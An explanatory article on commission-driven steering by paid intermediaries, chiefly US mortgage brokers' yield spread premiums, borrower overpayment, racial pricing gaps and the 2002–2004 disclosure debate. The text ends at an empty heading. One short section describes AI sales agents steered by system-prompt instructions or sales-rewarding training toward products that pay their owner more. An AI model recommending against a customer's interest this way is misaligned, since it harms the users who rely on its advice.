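# Steering by paid intermediaries, from mortgage brokers to AI sales agents

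## How an intermediary's pay can work against the customer

An intermediary is a person, firm or program that stands between a customer and sellers and influences what the customer buys. Examples include mortgage brokers, insurance agents, financial advisers, price comparison websites, and the AI systems that some companies now use to talk to shoppers and borrowers. Many intermediaries charge the customer little or nothing. Sellers pay them instead, and the amount often depends on whether the customer buys and which product they choose. This gives the intermediary a reason to recommend whatever pays best, whether or not it suits the customer. The best-documented case of this conflict of interest is that of US mortgage brokers before 2008.

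### Why customers use intermediaries

Most people take out a mortgage or choose a pension only a few times in their lives, so they get little practice. The products are complicated, and a bad choice may not show for years. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) defines what economists call credence goods as purchases in which an expert can tell better than the buyer what the buyer needs. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) points out that the buyer often cannot judge this even afterwards. A driver whose car runs again may be unable to tell whether it needed a new cooler or only a new gasket.

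Many customers rely on advice and do little to check it. *Financial Advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) collects the survey evidence. In the US, 73 percent of retail investors consult an adviser before buying shares. In the EU, 58 percent of recent buyers of investment products said that an adviser had influenced their choice. A British survey found that the large majority of buyers had consulted at most one source of information. In a survey of about 6,000 European buyers, more than half believed that advisers, or even the staff of a firm tied to one provider, gave completely independent advice.

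In the model in *Intermediation and Steering* (Teh and Wright, 2022), recommendations that respond to commissions raise both commissions and prices. Customers are better off with the intermediary only if searching for themselves would be hard enough. Prices in the model also rise with the number of competing sellers, whereas more competition usually lowers them.

### Ways of paying an intermediary

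A customer can pay an intermediary a flat fee or an hourly rate, which stays the same whatever the customer buys. An employer can pay a salary, as banks do, although a bank employee's promotion may still depend on sales targets. A commission is a payment that depends on a sale. It may be a percentage of the price, so that a bigger sale earns more, or it may vary by product, so that two sales of the same size earn different amounts. The yield spread premium, which lenders paid US mortgage brokers for loans at higher interest rates, varied by product.

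Actual contracts are more varied than these labels suggest. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, lists ways lenders may pay the people who arrange mortgages, including an hourly rate, a sum fixed in advance for every loan (such as $600), pay based on total loan volume, and pay based on the share of applications that end in a loan. None of these depends on the interest rate, but all except the hourly rate reward getting a loan signed.

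*How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2010) explains why competition from advisers who charge an honest fee may not drive out advice biased by commissions when customers are naive, meaning that they assume advice is unbiased. Suppose an adviser charges $200, and the customer expects a 50 percent chance of hearing "buy". If the adviser and the seller drop the fee and add $400 to the product's price, the two offers look equally good to the customer. But the higher price makes it worthwhile for the seller to pay a higher commission, which leads the adviser to say "buy" more often. If the true chance rises to 70 percent, the adviser and seller together collect an average of $280 instead of $200. A rival who charges openly cannot match what the free advice appears to offer, and in the model the fee falls to zero. Inderst and Ottaviani also mention more innocent reasons for indirect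 payment, such as customers' dislike of paying for advice that may lead to no purchase.

### What counts as steering

Steering means guiding a customer to an option because it pays the intermediary or its owner more, when another option would serve the customer better. US mortgage regulation restricts a similar practice. According to the Federal Reserve's *Compliance Guide to Small Entities*, a loan originator (someone paid to take mortgage applications or arrange loans) may not steer a consumer to a loan that pays the originator more than other loans the originator could have offered, unless the loan is in the consumer's interest.

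Under that exception, an adviser who presses hard for a product and earns more on it is not steering if the product is the better one for that customer.

Overcharging is different from steering. A mechanic who fits a gasket but bills for a cooler has done the right repair at the wrong price. In the short run, as Balafoutas and Kerschbamer note, this only moves money from the customer to the mechanic. Fitting a cooler that the car did not need also wastes the cooler. In one study of taxi rides that they review, about 45 percent of drivers took at least a short detour, which is the wrong service, while 11 percent asked for more than the distance driven justified. The distinction is less clear for mortgages, because two loans for the same sum can differ only in their interest rate. A broker who puts a borrower into the more expensive loan to earn higher pay is still steering if the broker could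 have arranged the cheaper one.

Commissions can also lead an intermediary to sell to a customer who should not buy at all. This can happen even when every product pays the same commission, because the intermediary earns no commission if the customer buys nothing. In *Misselling through Agents*, Inderst and Ottaviani (2009) use "misselling" for the sale of a product that does not match the customer's needs. In their model, the badly matched customer would have done better to buy nothing.

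Steering is defined by the reason for a recommendation, so one bad recommendation proves little, because incompetence can produce the same result. Researchers therefore look for recommendations that follow the pay across many sales. *Conflicts of Interest and Steering in Residential Brokerage* (2018) looks for this pattern in 653,475 home listings in eastern Massachusetts from 1998 to 2011. Homes that offered buyers' agents a lower commission rate were 5 percent less likely to sell and took 12 percent longer to do so. The study attributes the difference to buyers' agents avoiding those homes, rather than to differences between the sellers or less effort by the sellers' own agents.

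### A decision rule

Suppose that product A serves the customer better and product B pays the intermediary more. The intermediary recommends B when

**extra pay from B > w × the customer's loss from B**

where w is the weight that the intermediary gives to the customer's interest. At w = 0 the customer's loss counts for nothing. At w = 1 a dollar lost by the customer counts as much as a dollar earned by the intermediary.

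Suppose a broker earns $2,000 more on loan B than on loan A, but B leaves the borrower $6,000 worse off. Let w be the weight the broker gives a dollar of the borrower's loss relative to a dollar of the broker's own pay. If w is 0.25, the broker counts the loss as $1,500, which is less than the extra $2,000, and steers the borrower to B. If w is 0.5, the broker counts the loss as $3,000 and recommends A. The recommendation changes when w is one third. So a broker can care about borrowers to a fair degree and still steer them if the pay gap is large relative to the harm.

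The rule is a simple form of one in Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2012. Two firms there pay commissions to a single adviser, who knows more than the customer about which product fits but does not know for certain. Let q be the probability, in the adviser's judgement, that A is the better match, and let V be what a good match is worth to the customer over a bad one. The customer's expected loss from taking B is then (2q − 1) × V, and the adviser recommends B when the gap in commissions exceeds w times that amount. (Inderst and Ottaviani use the letter w for the weight and V multiplied together, and their adviser looks only at fit, whereas the loss in the rule above includes any difference in price.)

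A broker is more likely to steer a customer when unsure which option is better. With V at $6,000 and w at 0.5, a broker who is sure that A is better recommends A, as before. A broker who is only 80 percent sure expects the customer to lose $3,600 by not choosing A, counts that loss as $1,800, and recommends the other option for the extra $2,000.

Under the rule, the difference between the two payments affects the broker's choice between products, but their level does not. Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* (2011), an account of this research for general readers, gives the example of a broker who treats two companies alike when both pay the same commission, whether it is $1,000 or $10,000.

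The level of commission matters a great deal when the customer would do better to buy nothing, because an intermediary who says so loses the whole commission. Inderst and Ottaviani's 2009 model shows why a firm might tolerate the bad advice that results. One salesperson has to find customers and also tell them whether the product suits them, and the firm can observe neither task. It sees only sales and any later complaints. The firm has to reward sales to get the salesperson to look for customers, but the same reward tempts the salesperson to recommend the product to nearly everyone. Suppose the salesperson gets $100 with or without a sale and a further $25 for a sale, forfeits all of it if a customer complains, and can expect half of the badly matched customers to complain. By the model's formula, the salesperson gains from recommending the product only when the customer is at least 60 percent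 likely to benefit. If the bonus rises to about $67, the cut-off drops to 20 percent. The firm could restore the old standard by raising the fixed pay as well, but that costs money, so it settles for a lower standard than it would apply if its owner did the selling. The standard rises again when one person finds the customers and another advises them.

### The case for commissions

Inderst and Ottaviani argue that commissions can help customers as well as harm them, partly by encouraging advisers to make more effort. An adviser on a flat fee earns the same whether or not they look closely at the customer's circumstances. A commission gives the adviser a reason to find out whether a product fits. Inderst and Ottaviani expect this to matter most for products that suit only a few people, which an adviser might otherwise never consider.

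Inderst and Ottaviani also argue that a firm with lower supply costs earns a larger margin on each sale, so it can afford a higher commission, which tilts advice towards its product. Some tilt is efficient. If product A costs $1,000 less to supply than product B, the adviser should recommend A even when it is a slightly worse match, as long as the mismatch costs the customer less than $1,000. In their model of competing commissions, hidden commissions tilt advice too far when the adviser cares little about the customer and not far enough when the adviser cares a lot.

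"Efficient" here refers to everybody's gains added together. Each firm in the model charges the most that its customers will pay, so the customers keep none of the saving. The suggestion in Kellogg Insight that such incentives can benefit consumers therefore holds only if competition passes some of the saving on in lower prices. The firm with the lower costs must also be the one paying the higher commission. A payment that grows with the interest rate on a loan depends on what the borrower pays rather than on the lender's costs.

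### Remedies that follow from the rule

When an intermediary is paid the same for every product, the left side of the rule is zero. As Balafoutas and Kerschbamer explain, a mechanic who makes the same profit on a gasket as on a cooler has no reason to lie about which one the car needs. But equal pay also stops advice from favouring the cheaper supplier, and it does not help a customer who should buy nothing.

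Another approach works on the right side, by making the customer's loss weigh more. Legal duties, fines, the threat of losing a licence and the hope of repeat business all do this. In the example with w at 0.25, the weighted loss is $500 less than the extra pay, so an expected penalty of more than $500 leads the broker to recommend loan A again. If regulators catch one such sale in ten, the fine has to exceed $5,000. Professional ethics can have the same effect but don't guarantee it. Inderst and Ottaviani quote a 1948 editorial of the American Medical Association on the charge that some physicians chose the surgeon who would give them the largest share of the fee rather than the one best suited to operate.

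Disclosing an intermediary's pay to the customer does not at first change the intermediary's incentives. It works through the customer's reaction. A customer who sees that a product carries a high commission trusts the recommendation less and will pay less for the product, so its seller gains less by raising the commission, and commissions fall. This requires the customer to notice the disclosure and draw the inference. Inderst and Ottaviani think disclosure can be an "eye opener" for customers who had no idea of the conflict, but they doubt that it stands out enough in a face-to-face conversation, and where it does not they see a case for capping or banning commissions. When customers are already wary, disclosure can even reduce efficiency, because it cuts the cheaper supplier's commission by more than its rival's. According to Kellogg Insight, Ottaviani thinks disclosure is good policy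 where a broker's future reputation does not matter.

### When the intermediary is a program

Most AI systems that talk to customers rest on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce a reply by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. The company that deploys the model gives it a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see, on matters such as which products to offer and what tone to use. The company or the model's developer can also fine-tune the model, or train it further on chosen examples or rewards, which changes its behaviour in all later conversations. The model collects no commission itself, since the money goes to the company that deploys it or to a supplier whose contract pays for each result. A pay gap can still affect the recommendation, through a line in the system prompt or through training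 that rewards sales. For such a system, w describes a pattern in the recommendations, namely how large the customer's loss has to be, relative to the owner's gain, before the system recommends the better product. An outsider can estimate w by varying the pay and the loss and recording what the system recommends.

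## Paying US mortgage brokers for higher interest rates, 1990s to 2008

A US mortgage broker found a borrower, helped with the application and passed it to a wholesale lender, which supplied the money without dealing with the borrower directly. The broker lost nothing on the loan if the borrower stopped paying. At a January 2002 hearing, the president of the brokers' trade association estimated that brokers arranged about 65 percent of US home loans (Senate Banking Committee, *Predatory Mortgage Lending Practices*, 2003).

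### How a rate sheet worked

At least once a day, wholesale lenders sent brokers a rate sheet listing how much the lender would pay out per $100 of loan at each interest rate. *Diagnosing Consumer Confusion and Sub-Optimal Shopping Effort* (Woodward and Hall, 2010) reproduces a sheet from April 2000. The table applies some of that sheet's prices to a $100,000 loan with the rate guaranteed for 45 days.

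| Interest rate | Lender pays out per $100 | Effect on a $100,000 loan |
|---|---|---|
| 9.125% | 103.125 | Broker receives $3,125 |
| 8.875% | 102.375 | Broker receives $2,375 |
| 8.500% | 101.250 | Broker receives $1,250 |
| 8.125% | 100.000 | No payment either way |
| 7.750% | 98.375 | Borrower pays $1,625 |
| 7.500% | 97.375 | Borrower pays $2,625 |

The par rate on this sheet was 8.125 percent. At rates above par, the lender paid the broker the excess over $100, called the yield spread premium. At rates below par, the borrower made up the shortfall in cash, usually called "points". Lenders could afford the premium because a loan at a higher rate brings in more interest. The premium rose less steeply at high rates because borrowers with expensive loans tend to refinance sooner.

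On a 30-year loan of $100,000, the monthly payment is about $742 at 8.125 percent and $796 at 8.875 percent. After seven years, which Woodward and Hall treat as a typical life for a mortgage, the borrower at the higher rate has paid about $4,500 more and still owes about $900 more. The higher rate has earned the broker an extra $2,375 and cost the borrower roughly $5,300. Under the decision rule in the previous section, a broker who values a dollar of the borrower's loss at less than about 45 cents will recommend the more expensive loan, unless the borrower gets something in return.

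Borrowers rarely knew about this schedule. In the usual conversation, as Woodward and Hall describe it, the broker mentioned having access to dozens of lenders but not that each paid more for a higher rate. The broker then proposed a rate with as large a premium as the borrower seemed likely to accept. The premium appeared on the settlement form at closing, but by then the borrower had agreed to the loan and often needed it to buy a house.

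A widely used example comes from *Bans on Yield-Spread Premiums and Steering* (2007) by the Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group that was campaigning for a ban. A broker earns a 2 percent premium, or $4,000, for steering a family into a $200,000 subprime loan (a loan for borrowers with weaker credit, at a higher rate) that costs them $10,000 too much over four years. The Center does not show how it calculated the $10,000. That figure implies a rate about 1.25 percentage points higher, whereas on the April 2000 sheet an increase of 0.625 points earned a 2 percent premium. With that smaller increase, the family would have lost about $5,000. Subprime lenders may well have required a larger increase for the same premium, but the example is an illustration, not a measured average.

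### When a premium helps the borrower

The industry argued in its defence that a premium lets people buy a house without much cash. Suppose a broker wants $2,375 for arranging the $100,000 loan above. The borrower can pay in cash and take the par rate, or pay nothing at closing and take 8.875 percent. A borrower who sells or refinances within about three years comes out ahead with the higher rate, because the extra cost has not yet reached $2,375.

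Woodward and Hall made a fuller calculation using rate sheets dated May 31, 2000, from a dozen large lenders. They gave their hypothetical borrower a discount rate of 9 percent, meaning that $109 due in a year counts the same as $100 today. The lowest rate on offer was best if the borrower expected to keep the loan for seven years. If the borrower expected to keep it for only four, the best choice was a rate of 9.25 percent, with a large premium to pay the broker.

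Senator Paul Sarbanes, who chaired the 2002 hearing, thought abuse was widespread but accepted that a premium was legitimate when the broker disclosed the total fee and the borrower chose to pay it through the interest rate. The brokers' association said brokers' income was not unusual, because lenders who dealt directly with borrowers earned similar income when they sold their loans to investors.

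This defence depends on the broker charging the borrower less cash in exchange for the premium. Woodward and Hall give an example in which the broker's costs, mostly time, come to $2,400. The lender pays a premium of $2,300 and the borrower pays $1,500 in cash, so the broker collects $3,800. A borrower who understood the arrangement could have insisted on paying only $100.

Beatrice Hiers, a federal employee from Maryland who testified at the hearing, asked a broker in 1997 for a fixed rate of 7 percent or better, which another lender had been willing to offer her. On the day of closing she got an adjustable rate of 7 percent instead. She paid the broker a $1,544 origination fee and $4,736 in points, which are supposed to lower the interest rate. The lender then paid the broker $4,538.87 for delivering the loan at an above-par rate. According to Hiers, the lender's rate sheet showed that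 she qualified for the same adjustable loan at about 5.5 percent with no premium. The committee had picked its witnesses to illustrate abuse, so her case is not evidence of how often this happened.

### How much of the premium borrowers got back

If premiums fully replaced cash fees, borrowers would pay a dollar less in cash fees for each extra dollar of premium. Jackson and Burlingame (2007), in *Kickbacks or Compensation*, tested this on about 3,000 loans from one large lender. Their best estimate was that borrowers got less than 35 cents of value for each dollar of premium.

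Howell Jackson, a Harvard law professor, had presented an earlier version of the study at the 2002 hearing, with an estimate of 25 cents. He reported that 85 to 90 percent of the borrowers in the sample, who were mainly middle-class and had good credit, had paid a premium. It averaged $1,800, and brokers earned $1,046 more on loans with a premium than on those without. Many borrowers could have covered their closing costs more cheaply by borrowing slightly more. Jackson also treated the premium as a form of credit and compared the closing costs it saved with the extra interest borrowers paid. The implied interest rate was around 114 percent a year, or perhaps 90 percent.

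Other data give broadly similar results. Woodward found in 2003 that direct charges were 55 cents lower for each dollar of premium. Berndt, Hollifield and Sandås (2020), in *What Broker Charges Reveal About Subprime Mortgage Credit Risk*, put the reduction at about 34 cents, using 668,582 loans that brokers arranged for New Century, one of the largest subprime lenders.

These estimates could be biased because they compare different borrowers. An applicant with missing documents may take up more of the broker's time and so pay both a higher premium and a higher fee, which would make the offset look smaller than it was. The studies adjust for some differences between loans, and Berndt and colleagues adjust for many. The bias would have to be large for the true offset to be a dollar rather than the estimated 34 cents.

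### What borrowers overpaid

Woodward and Hall asked how much borrowers overpaid for brokers' services in total. They used 1,525 loans from six weeks of 2001, all insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency that insures mortgages on modestly priced homes. The average loan was about $113,000. Brokers collected an average of $4,111 per loan, a little more than half of it from premiums.

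Nobody could observe what it cost a broker to arrange each loan, so Woodward and Hall inferred it from a model of shopping. In the model, a borrower gets quotes from several brokers and plays them off against each other until only one is left. The price ends up at the cost of the second-cheapest broker, who drops out at that point. Let B be the share of brokers whose cost is at or below some price, H the share of borrowers who pay that price or less, and N the number of brokers each borrower approaches. Then

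**H = 1 − (1 − B)^N − N × B × (1 − B)^(N − 1)**

The first subtracted term is the chance that no broker's cost is as low as the price, and the second is the chance that exactly one broker's is. With two brokers, the formula reduces to H = B².

Half of white borrowers in a typical neighbourhood with a $100,000 loan and a credit score of 650 paid $3,194 or less. If they all compared two brokers, about 71 percent of brokers must have had costs at or below that amount, since 0.71 squared is about one half. With the same 71 percent and three brokers, the formula implies that a third quote would have raised the share of these borrowers paying $3,194 or less from 50 to 79 percent.

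Over the whole range of prices, one more quote would have saved such a borrower a little under $1,000, and two more about $1,400. On a $200,000 loan, the savings would have been about $1,850 and $2,650. Woodward and Hall doubted that people would knowingly give up so much to avoid talking to another broker, and concluded that borrowers did not understand how the market worked. They conceded that some people may dislike bargaining enough for this to be rational. The estimated savings also depend on their assumption that borrowers got two quotes. They chose two because three or four would imply implausibly high costs for brokers, and because surveys show that borrowers seldom seek more.

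Their other main finding was that borrowers who paid their broker almost entirely through the premium paid the least, which fits badly with the idea that the premium itself was the problem. For the typical borrower described above, the median total charge was $2,393 when cash made up less than a tenth of it, and $3,837 when cash made up 30 to 40 percent. Borrowers who paid nearly all in cash also did fairly well, at $2,827, though few loans were like this. Borrowers who mixed cash and premium got the worst deals. Among those who paid 60 to 70 percent in cash, one in ten paid $8,460 or more.

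Woodward and Hall offer two explanations. A borrower who refuses to pay any cash has only the interest rate to compare, which makes shopping easier. And some borrowers had so little cash and income that the broker had to accept a small profit or lose the loan. Either way, the borrowers who lost most paid a full cash fee without realising that the lender was also paying the broker for their high interest rate. These figures count only the premium the lender paid, but a borrower who kept a high-rate loan for many years paid more than that in extra interest.

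Brokers did not necessarily get rich from this. Almost anyone could become a broker, and Woodward and Hall think brokers spent most of the gains on finding more customers who would overpay.

### Broker revenue and missed payments

Expensive loans are harder to repay, so steering could also have led to defaults. Berndt and colleagues examined this using the New Century loans, made from 1997 to 2006. Brokers earned an average of about $5,300 per loan, with $3,700 in direct fees from the borrower and $1,600 in premiums. About 10 percent of borrowers fell at least 60 days behind within a year when the broker earned 1 to 2 percent of the loan amount, compared with 19 percent when the broker earned more than 5 percent.

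Part of that gap arises because small loans are riskier and cost more to arrange as a percentage of their size. Berndt and colleagues therefore estimated the chance each month that a loan with no earlier delinquency would become delinquent. They held constant what the lender knew when it approved the loan, including the interest rate, the credit score, the borrower's debts and income, and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. Each additional percentage point of broker revenue was then associated with 6.4 percent higher odds of a first delinquency. For a loan with a 1 percent monthly chance, that means about 1.06 percent.

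Separating the two kinds of revenue showed that an extra percentage point in direct fees went with 7.6 percent higher odds of delinquency, while the premium had no detectable effect. An earlier version of the paper, *The Role of Mortgage Brokers in the Subprime Crisis* (Berndt, Hollifield and Sandås, 2010), found that unusually high premiums went with fewer delinquencies, but the final version does not repeat this result.

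The New Century results neither support nor refute the simple account of the crisis, in which premiums pushed borrowers into loans they could not afford and those loans failed. The premium depends mainly on the interest rate, and the model holds the rate constant, so any harm the premium did by raising the rate would appear as an effect of the rate. In the same model, one extra percentage point of interest was associated with roughly 40 percent higher odds of delinquency. That figure does not isolate the effect of steering, because lenders also charge higher rates to people who are more likely to default.

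Berndt and colleagues argue that borrowers who paid high fees were riskier to begin with, so the fees did not necessarily cause the missed payments. A broker who has met the applicant may learn that the applicant's job is insecure or stated income inflated, which the lender cannot see. Such an applicant has more to gain from a loan that the lender has underpriced, and will pay the broker more to get it. In line with this, the link between fees and missed payments was weaker for refinancing, where the lender tends to know more about the borrower, and for brokers who dealt with New Century often and had a relationship to protect.

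### Borrowers sent from one lender to another

If the premium encouraged steering, loans from brokers should have cost more than similar loans from lenders who dealt with borrowers directly. *Steered Wrong*, a study from the Center for Responsible Lending, reported that a typical subprime borrower with a $166,000 mortgage would pay $5,222 more over the first four years by going through a broker. In *Mortgage brokers gave subprime borrowers overpriced home loans*, the center said this was because brokers pushed harder on customers who seemed less confident and because subprime lenders paid brokers for higher rates. The center's analysis matched loans on credit score, home equity and other factors, but people who go to brokers may differ in ways that such data do not record. Berndt and colleagues cited one academic study that found broker loans cost more and another that found no such difference.

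Lenders could steer borrowers too, by turning down an applicant who qualified for an ordinary loan and referring them to a sister company that sold more profitable loans. To look for this, Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues (2016), in *Loan Product Steering in Mortgage Markets*, searched mortgage records from 1998 to 2006 for people who were refused by one lender and soon afterwards approved by another. They classed borrowers as steered if both lenders belonged to the same banking group, and compared them with similar people who were also refused but then got a loan from an unrelated lender.

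The steered borrowers' delinquency rate was 1.2 to 3.0 percentage points lower than that of the other borrowers, in a sample where the average was 7 percent. This is evidence against the explanation that the first lender refused them as bad risks, since they would then have defaulted at least as often as the others. Yet their loans cost 0.35 to 0.72 percentage points more per year, counting both interest and certain fees, or roughly $700 to $1,440 in the first year on a $200,000 loan.

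The steered borrowers were also 88 percent more likely than the average borrower to have a penalty for early repayment, and 81 percent more likely to have an option ARM, an adjustable-rate loan on which the borrower can pay so little each month that the debt grows. Women, people borrowing alone and people in poorer areas were more likely to be in the steered group.

Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a loan from an affiliate shows only that steering may have taken place. Some of the cost difference they found may also reflect shopping around, which their comparison does not fully account for. Borrowers in the control group had found another lender on their own, and people who shop around tend to get better rates, as Woodward and Hall's results suggest. The study also has no data on pay, and a banking group that earns more from the second loan has a motive to steer whether or not its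 loan officers receive a commission.

### Higher charges for Black and Hispanic borrowers

In Woodward and Hall's sample, African-American borrowers paid brokers about $940 more at the median than white borrowers with similar loans, credit scores and neighbourhoods. Latino borrowers paid about $910 more. In 2002, Jackson found smaller average gaps of $474 for African-American borrowers and $580 for Latino borrowers. A higher risk of default cannot easily explain these gaps, since brokers did not bear that risk. Brokers may have discriminated, or they may have charged more to anyone they expected not to bargain. Woodward and Hall also mention that minority applicants, whom lenders turned down more often, may have been more reluctant to shop around.

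In December 2011 the Justice Department announced a $335 million settlement with Countrywide Financial, a large mortgage lender that Bank of America had bought in 2008. In this settlement, the department's largest over discrimination in home lending, it alleged that between 2004 and 2008 Countrywide had charged more than 200,000 African-American and Hispanic borrowers higher fees and rates than comparable white borrowers, or placed them in subprime loans although they qualified for better ones. Our Weekly (2012), a Los Angeles newspaper, put the number steered into subprime loans at 10,000.

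Inman (2011), a property news service, reported that the complaint against Countrywide centred on the freedom it gave its loan officers and brokers to vary a loan's interest rate. In one example from the case, African-American borrowers in Los Angeles with $200,000 loans paid an average of $1,200 more in fees than comparable white customers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *BofA to pay $335 million to settle fair-lending claims* (2011), Thomas Perez, who led the Justice Department's civil rights division, said that the victims had probably been thrilled to get a loan and had no idea they could have had a better one. Bank of America responded that the alleged conduct took place before it bought Countrywide.

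Wells Fargo settled a similar case in July 2012 for at least $175 million, while denying the claims. The Justice Department alleged that the bank had let brokers set rates and fees without regard to a borrower's credit risk, and that about 30,000 African-American and Hispanic borrowers had paid more as a result. It also alleged that about 4,000 others had received subprime loans when similar white borrowers got prime ones. The settlement provided $125 million for borrowers who had used brokers and $50 million to help people in affected areas with down payments.

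Both companies settled, so no court tested these claims at trial. The cases also concerned differences between racial groups, so a broker who overcharged everyone equally would not have appeared in them. They show how a lender could give brokers a reason to look for customers who will not object, by letting brokers choose the rate and paying them more for a higher one.

### How much of the harm came from pay

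The average premium on a New Century loan was $1,600. If each dollar of it reduced direct fees by 34 cents, then by a rough estimate the borrower failed to recover $1,050, a fifth of the $5,300 that the broker earned. Apart from the premium, the broker earned $3,700 in fees that did not depend on the interest rate. Borrowers who compared only one or two brokers could have overpaid those fees under any pay scheme.

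The true figure could be higher or lower than $1,050. It would be higher for people who kept their loans for a long time, since their extra interest eventually exceeded the premium. It would be lower if brokers without premiums had charged larger fees to cover their costs. Berndt and colleagues estimated in 2010 that only about $1,100 of the $5,300 was profit, which suggests that many brokers would have had to raise their fees.

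The Center for Responsible Lending's national estimate is much larger. The center calculated that 1.5 million families who took out subprime loans in 2005 would pay an extra $2.6 billion a year because of premiums, or more than $1,700 per family. That total includes all the extra interest, without subtracting the part of the premium that reduced closing costs.

No comparable estimate exists for defaults. The higher rates that earned brokers their premiums probably made some loans harder to repay. But none of these studies compares brokers paid this way with similar brokers paid differently, so they don't establish what share, if any, of the foreclosures after 2007 resulted from the premium.

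## Disclosure as the first remedy, 2002 to 2010

Few borrowers knew that lenders paid brokers more for a higher interest rate, so an obvious remedy was to tell them. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest include disclosure.

### The 2002 proposal

US law requires lenders and brokers to give borrowers a Good Faith Estimate, a list of expected closing costs, within three days of an application. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) wrote the rules for these estimates, but in 2002 they had no standard form. Two brokers could list different charges, or give the same charge different names, which made their estimates almost impossible to compare, according to HUD's *Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act (RESPA)* (2008).

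In July 2002 HUD proposed a standard form on which brokers would have to show the yield spread premium. Suppose a broker collected $4,000 on a loan, including $2,500 from the lender. The form would show an origination charge of $4,000, a "lender payment to borrower for higher interest rate" of $2,500, and a net charge of $1,500. HUD believed that many borrowers wrongly assumed the broker was shopping on their behalf. Once they saw the $2,500, they might look for a cheaper loan or bargain for a larger share of the money.

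Lenders who dealt directly with borrowers would not have to disclose anything similar. Such a lender might charge the same interest rate and the same $1,500, and earn just as much from the high rate by keeping or selling the loan, but its form would show only the $1,500. HUD also defined brokers narrowly, so the disclosure would have applied to only about a third of new mortgages.

Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and competition, supported most of the proposal but objected to this part. Shoppers compare prices without knowing a shop's markup, and the staff thought mortgage borrowers should likewise compare interest rates, monthly payments and upfront costs. They feared that a borrower comparing the two forms would mistake the $4,000 for the broker's price and choose the direct lender, even though the loans cost the same.

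### The Federal Trade Commission experiment

FTC economists Lacko and Pappalardo tested this in February and March 2003 with 517 people recruited in eight shopping malls around the country (*The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*, 2004). All had taken out a mortgage in the past three years or were shopping for one.

Each participant compared the loans in two pairs. In the first pair, both loans were for $150,000 at 5.75 percent, with the same monthly payment, but one had an origination charge of $1,200 and the other $1,500. The first loan was $300 cheaper and no worse in any other way. In the second pair, the two loans cost the same. For each pair, participants said which loan would cost them less, or that both cost the same, and which they would choose.

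The forms identified the loans only by letters, but Lacko and Pappalardo treated one in each pair as a broker's loan and the other as a direct lender's. In the first pair, the broker's loan was cheaper. Three groups of about 100 people saw a premium on the broker's loan, so their form for that loan listed a $4,300 charge, a $3,100 premium and a $1,200 net charge. Two control groups saw only the net charge.

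Each of the three groups saw a different version of the disclosure. The first version followed HUD's 2002 proposal. The second, drawn up after talks with HUD staff, was two pages long. It showed the premium on the second page, as a "charge or credit for the specific interest rate chosen". The third had the same two-page layout but used wording by FTC staff, with the premium described as a "rebate". The table gives the percentage of each group.

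| Form | Identified the cheaper loan | Chose the cheaper loan | Chose the more expensive loan | Saw that equal loans cost the same | Equal loans: chose the lender's | Equal loans: chose the broker's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 form, no premium | 89 | 94 | 0 | 99 | 3 | 1 |
| 2002 form, premium shown | 71 | 65 | 25 | 49 | 57 | 5 |
| Two-page form, no premium | 90 | 85 | 3 | 95 | 7 | 7 |
| Two-page form, premium shown | 72 | 70 | 16 | 53 | 46 | 17 |
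| Two-page form, FTC wording | 63 | 60 | 27 | 57 | 48 | 13 |

On average, the disclosure cut the share of people who chose the cheaper loan by 23.5 percentage points. When the loans cost the same, most people in the control groups said they would take either. When the premium was shown, more than 60 percent of each group chose one of the two loans, mostly the direct lender's. Moving the premium to the second page and rewording it reduced this bias against the broker, but much of it remained.

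Even participants who understood the premium made mistakes. Lacko and Pappalardo asked participants what the disclosure meant, and judged that about a quarter of those who had seen it explained it correctly. Only 55 percent of that quarter had answered both cost questions correctly, compared with 88 percent of the control groups. Lacko and Pappalardo acknowledge that the grading was rough, but the result suggests that a better explanation of the premium would not have solved the problem. Every form also gave the total settlement cost, which was all that anyone needed to compare these loans. Some participants apparently thought they would have to pay the premium themselves, or pay the full charge before the premium was deducted.

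Lacko and Pappalardo illustrated the possible cost by supposing that the same share of all borrowers made the same $300 mistake. With 11.1 million new mortgages a year, borrowers would lose between $420 million and $839 million annually. They did not offer this as a forecast. Their forms were shorter than real ones, so participants were more likely to notice the premium than borrowers with a full set of papers would be.

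The experiment also never showed participants a broker's loan that was worse than the direct lender's, which was the situation that worried HUD. In that case, a bias against loans with a premium would have pushed them towards the right answer. Participants also could not bargain with the broker, which was one of the ways HUD expected disclosure to help. The experiment gives good evidence that disclosing the premium can steer people away from a broker's good offer, but it did not test whether disclosure protects them from a bad one.

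### Why HUD withdrew the proposal

The FTC gave HUD the results in October 2003 and published them in February 2004, according to National Mortgage News' *FTC Broker Comp Proposal Confusing*. By then HUD had sent a final version of the rule to the White House budget office for review. It withdrew the rule in March 2004.

The experiment was only one of several reasons HUD withdrew the proposal. HUD had received more than 40,000 comments on it. Consumer groups largely supported the disclosure of brokers' pay, but the brokers' trade association opposed the way HUD wanted to do it. Another part of the plan, which would have let companies sell closing services as a package at a guaranteed price, divided lenders, title insurers and consumer groups. ALTA's *RESPA decision relieves real estate groups* (2004) reported that Alphonso Jackson, HUD's acting secretary, attributed the withdrawal to the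 concerns of industry, consumer groups and members of Congress, and to comments from the budget office.

Jackson also needed Senate confirmation. Senator Wayne Allard had told him at a hearing that he could not back the nomination while HUD went ahead with the changes. In the Southeast Missourian's *HUD pulls plan over closing costs*, Jackson denied that he had dropped the plan to win Allard's support.

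OMB took the experiment seriously. In a letter to Jackson, OMB (2004) urged HUD to ensure that the final forms did not bias borrowers when they saw the premium. It also noted that the FTC had tested early drafts and that HUD had since done more testing.

### How disclosure can change the advice

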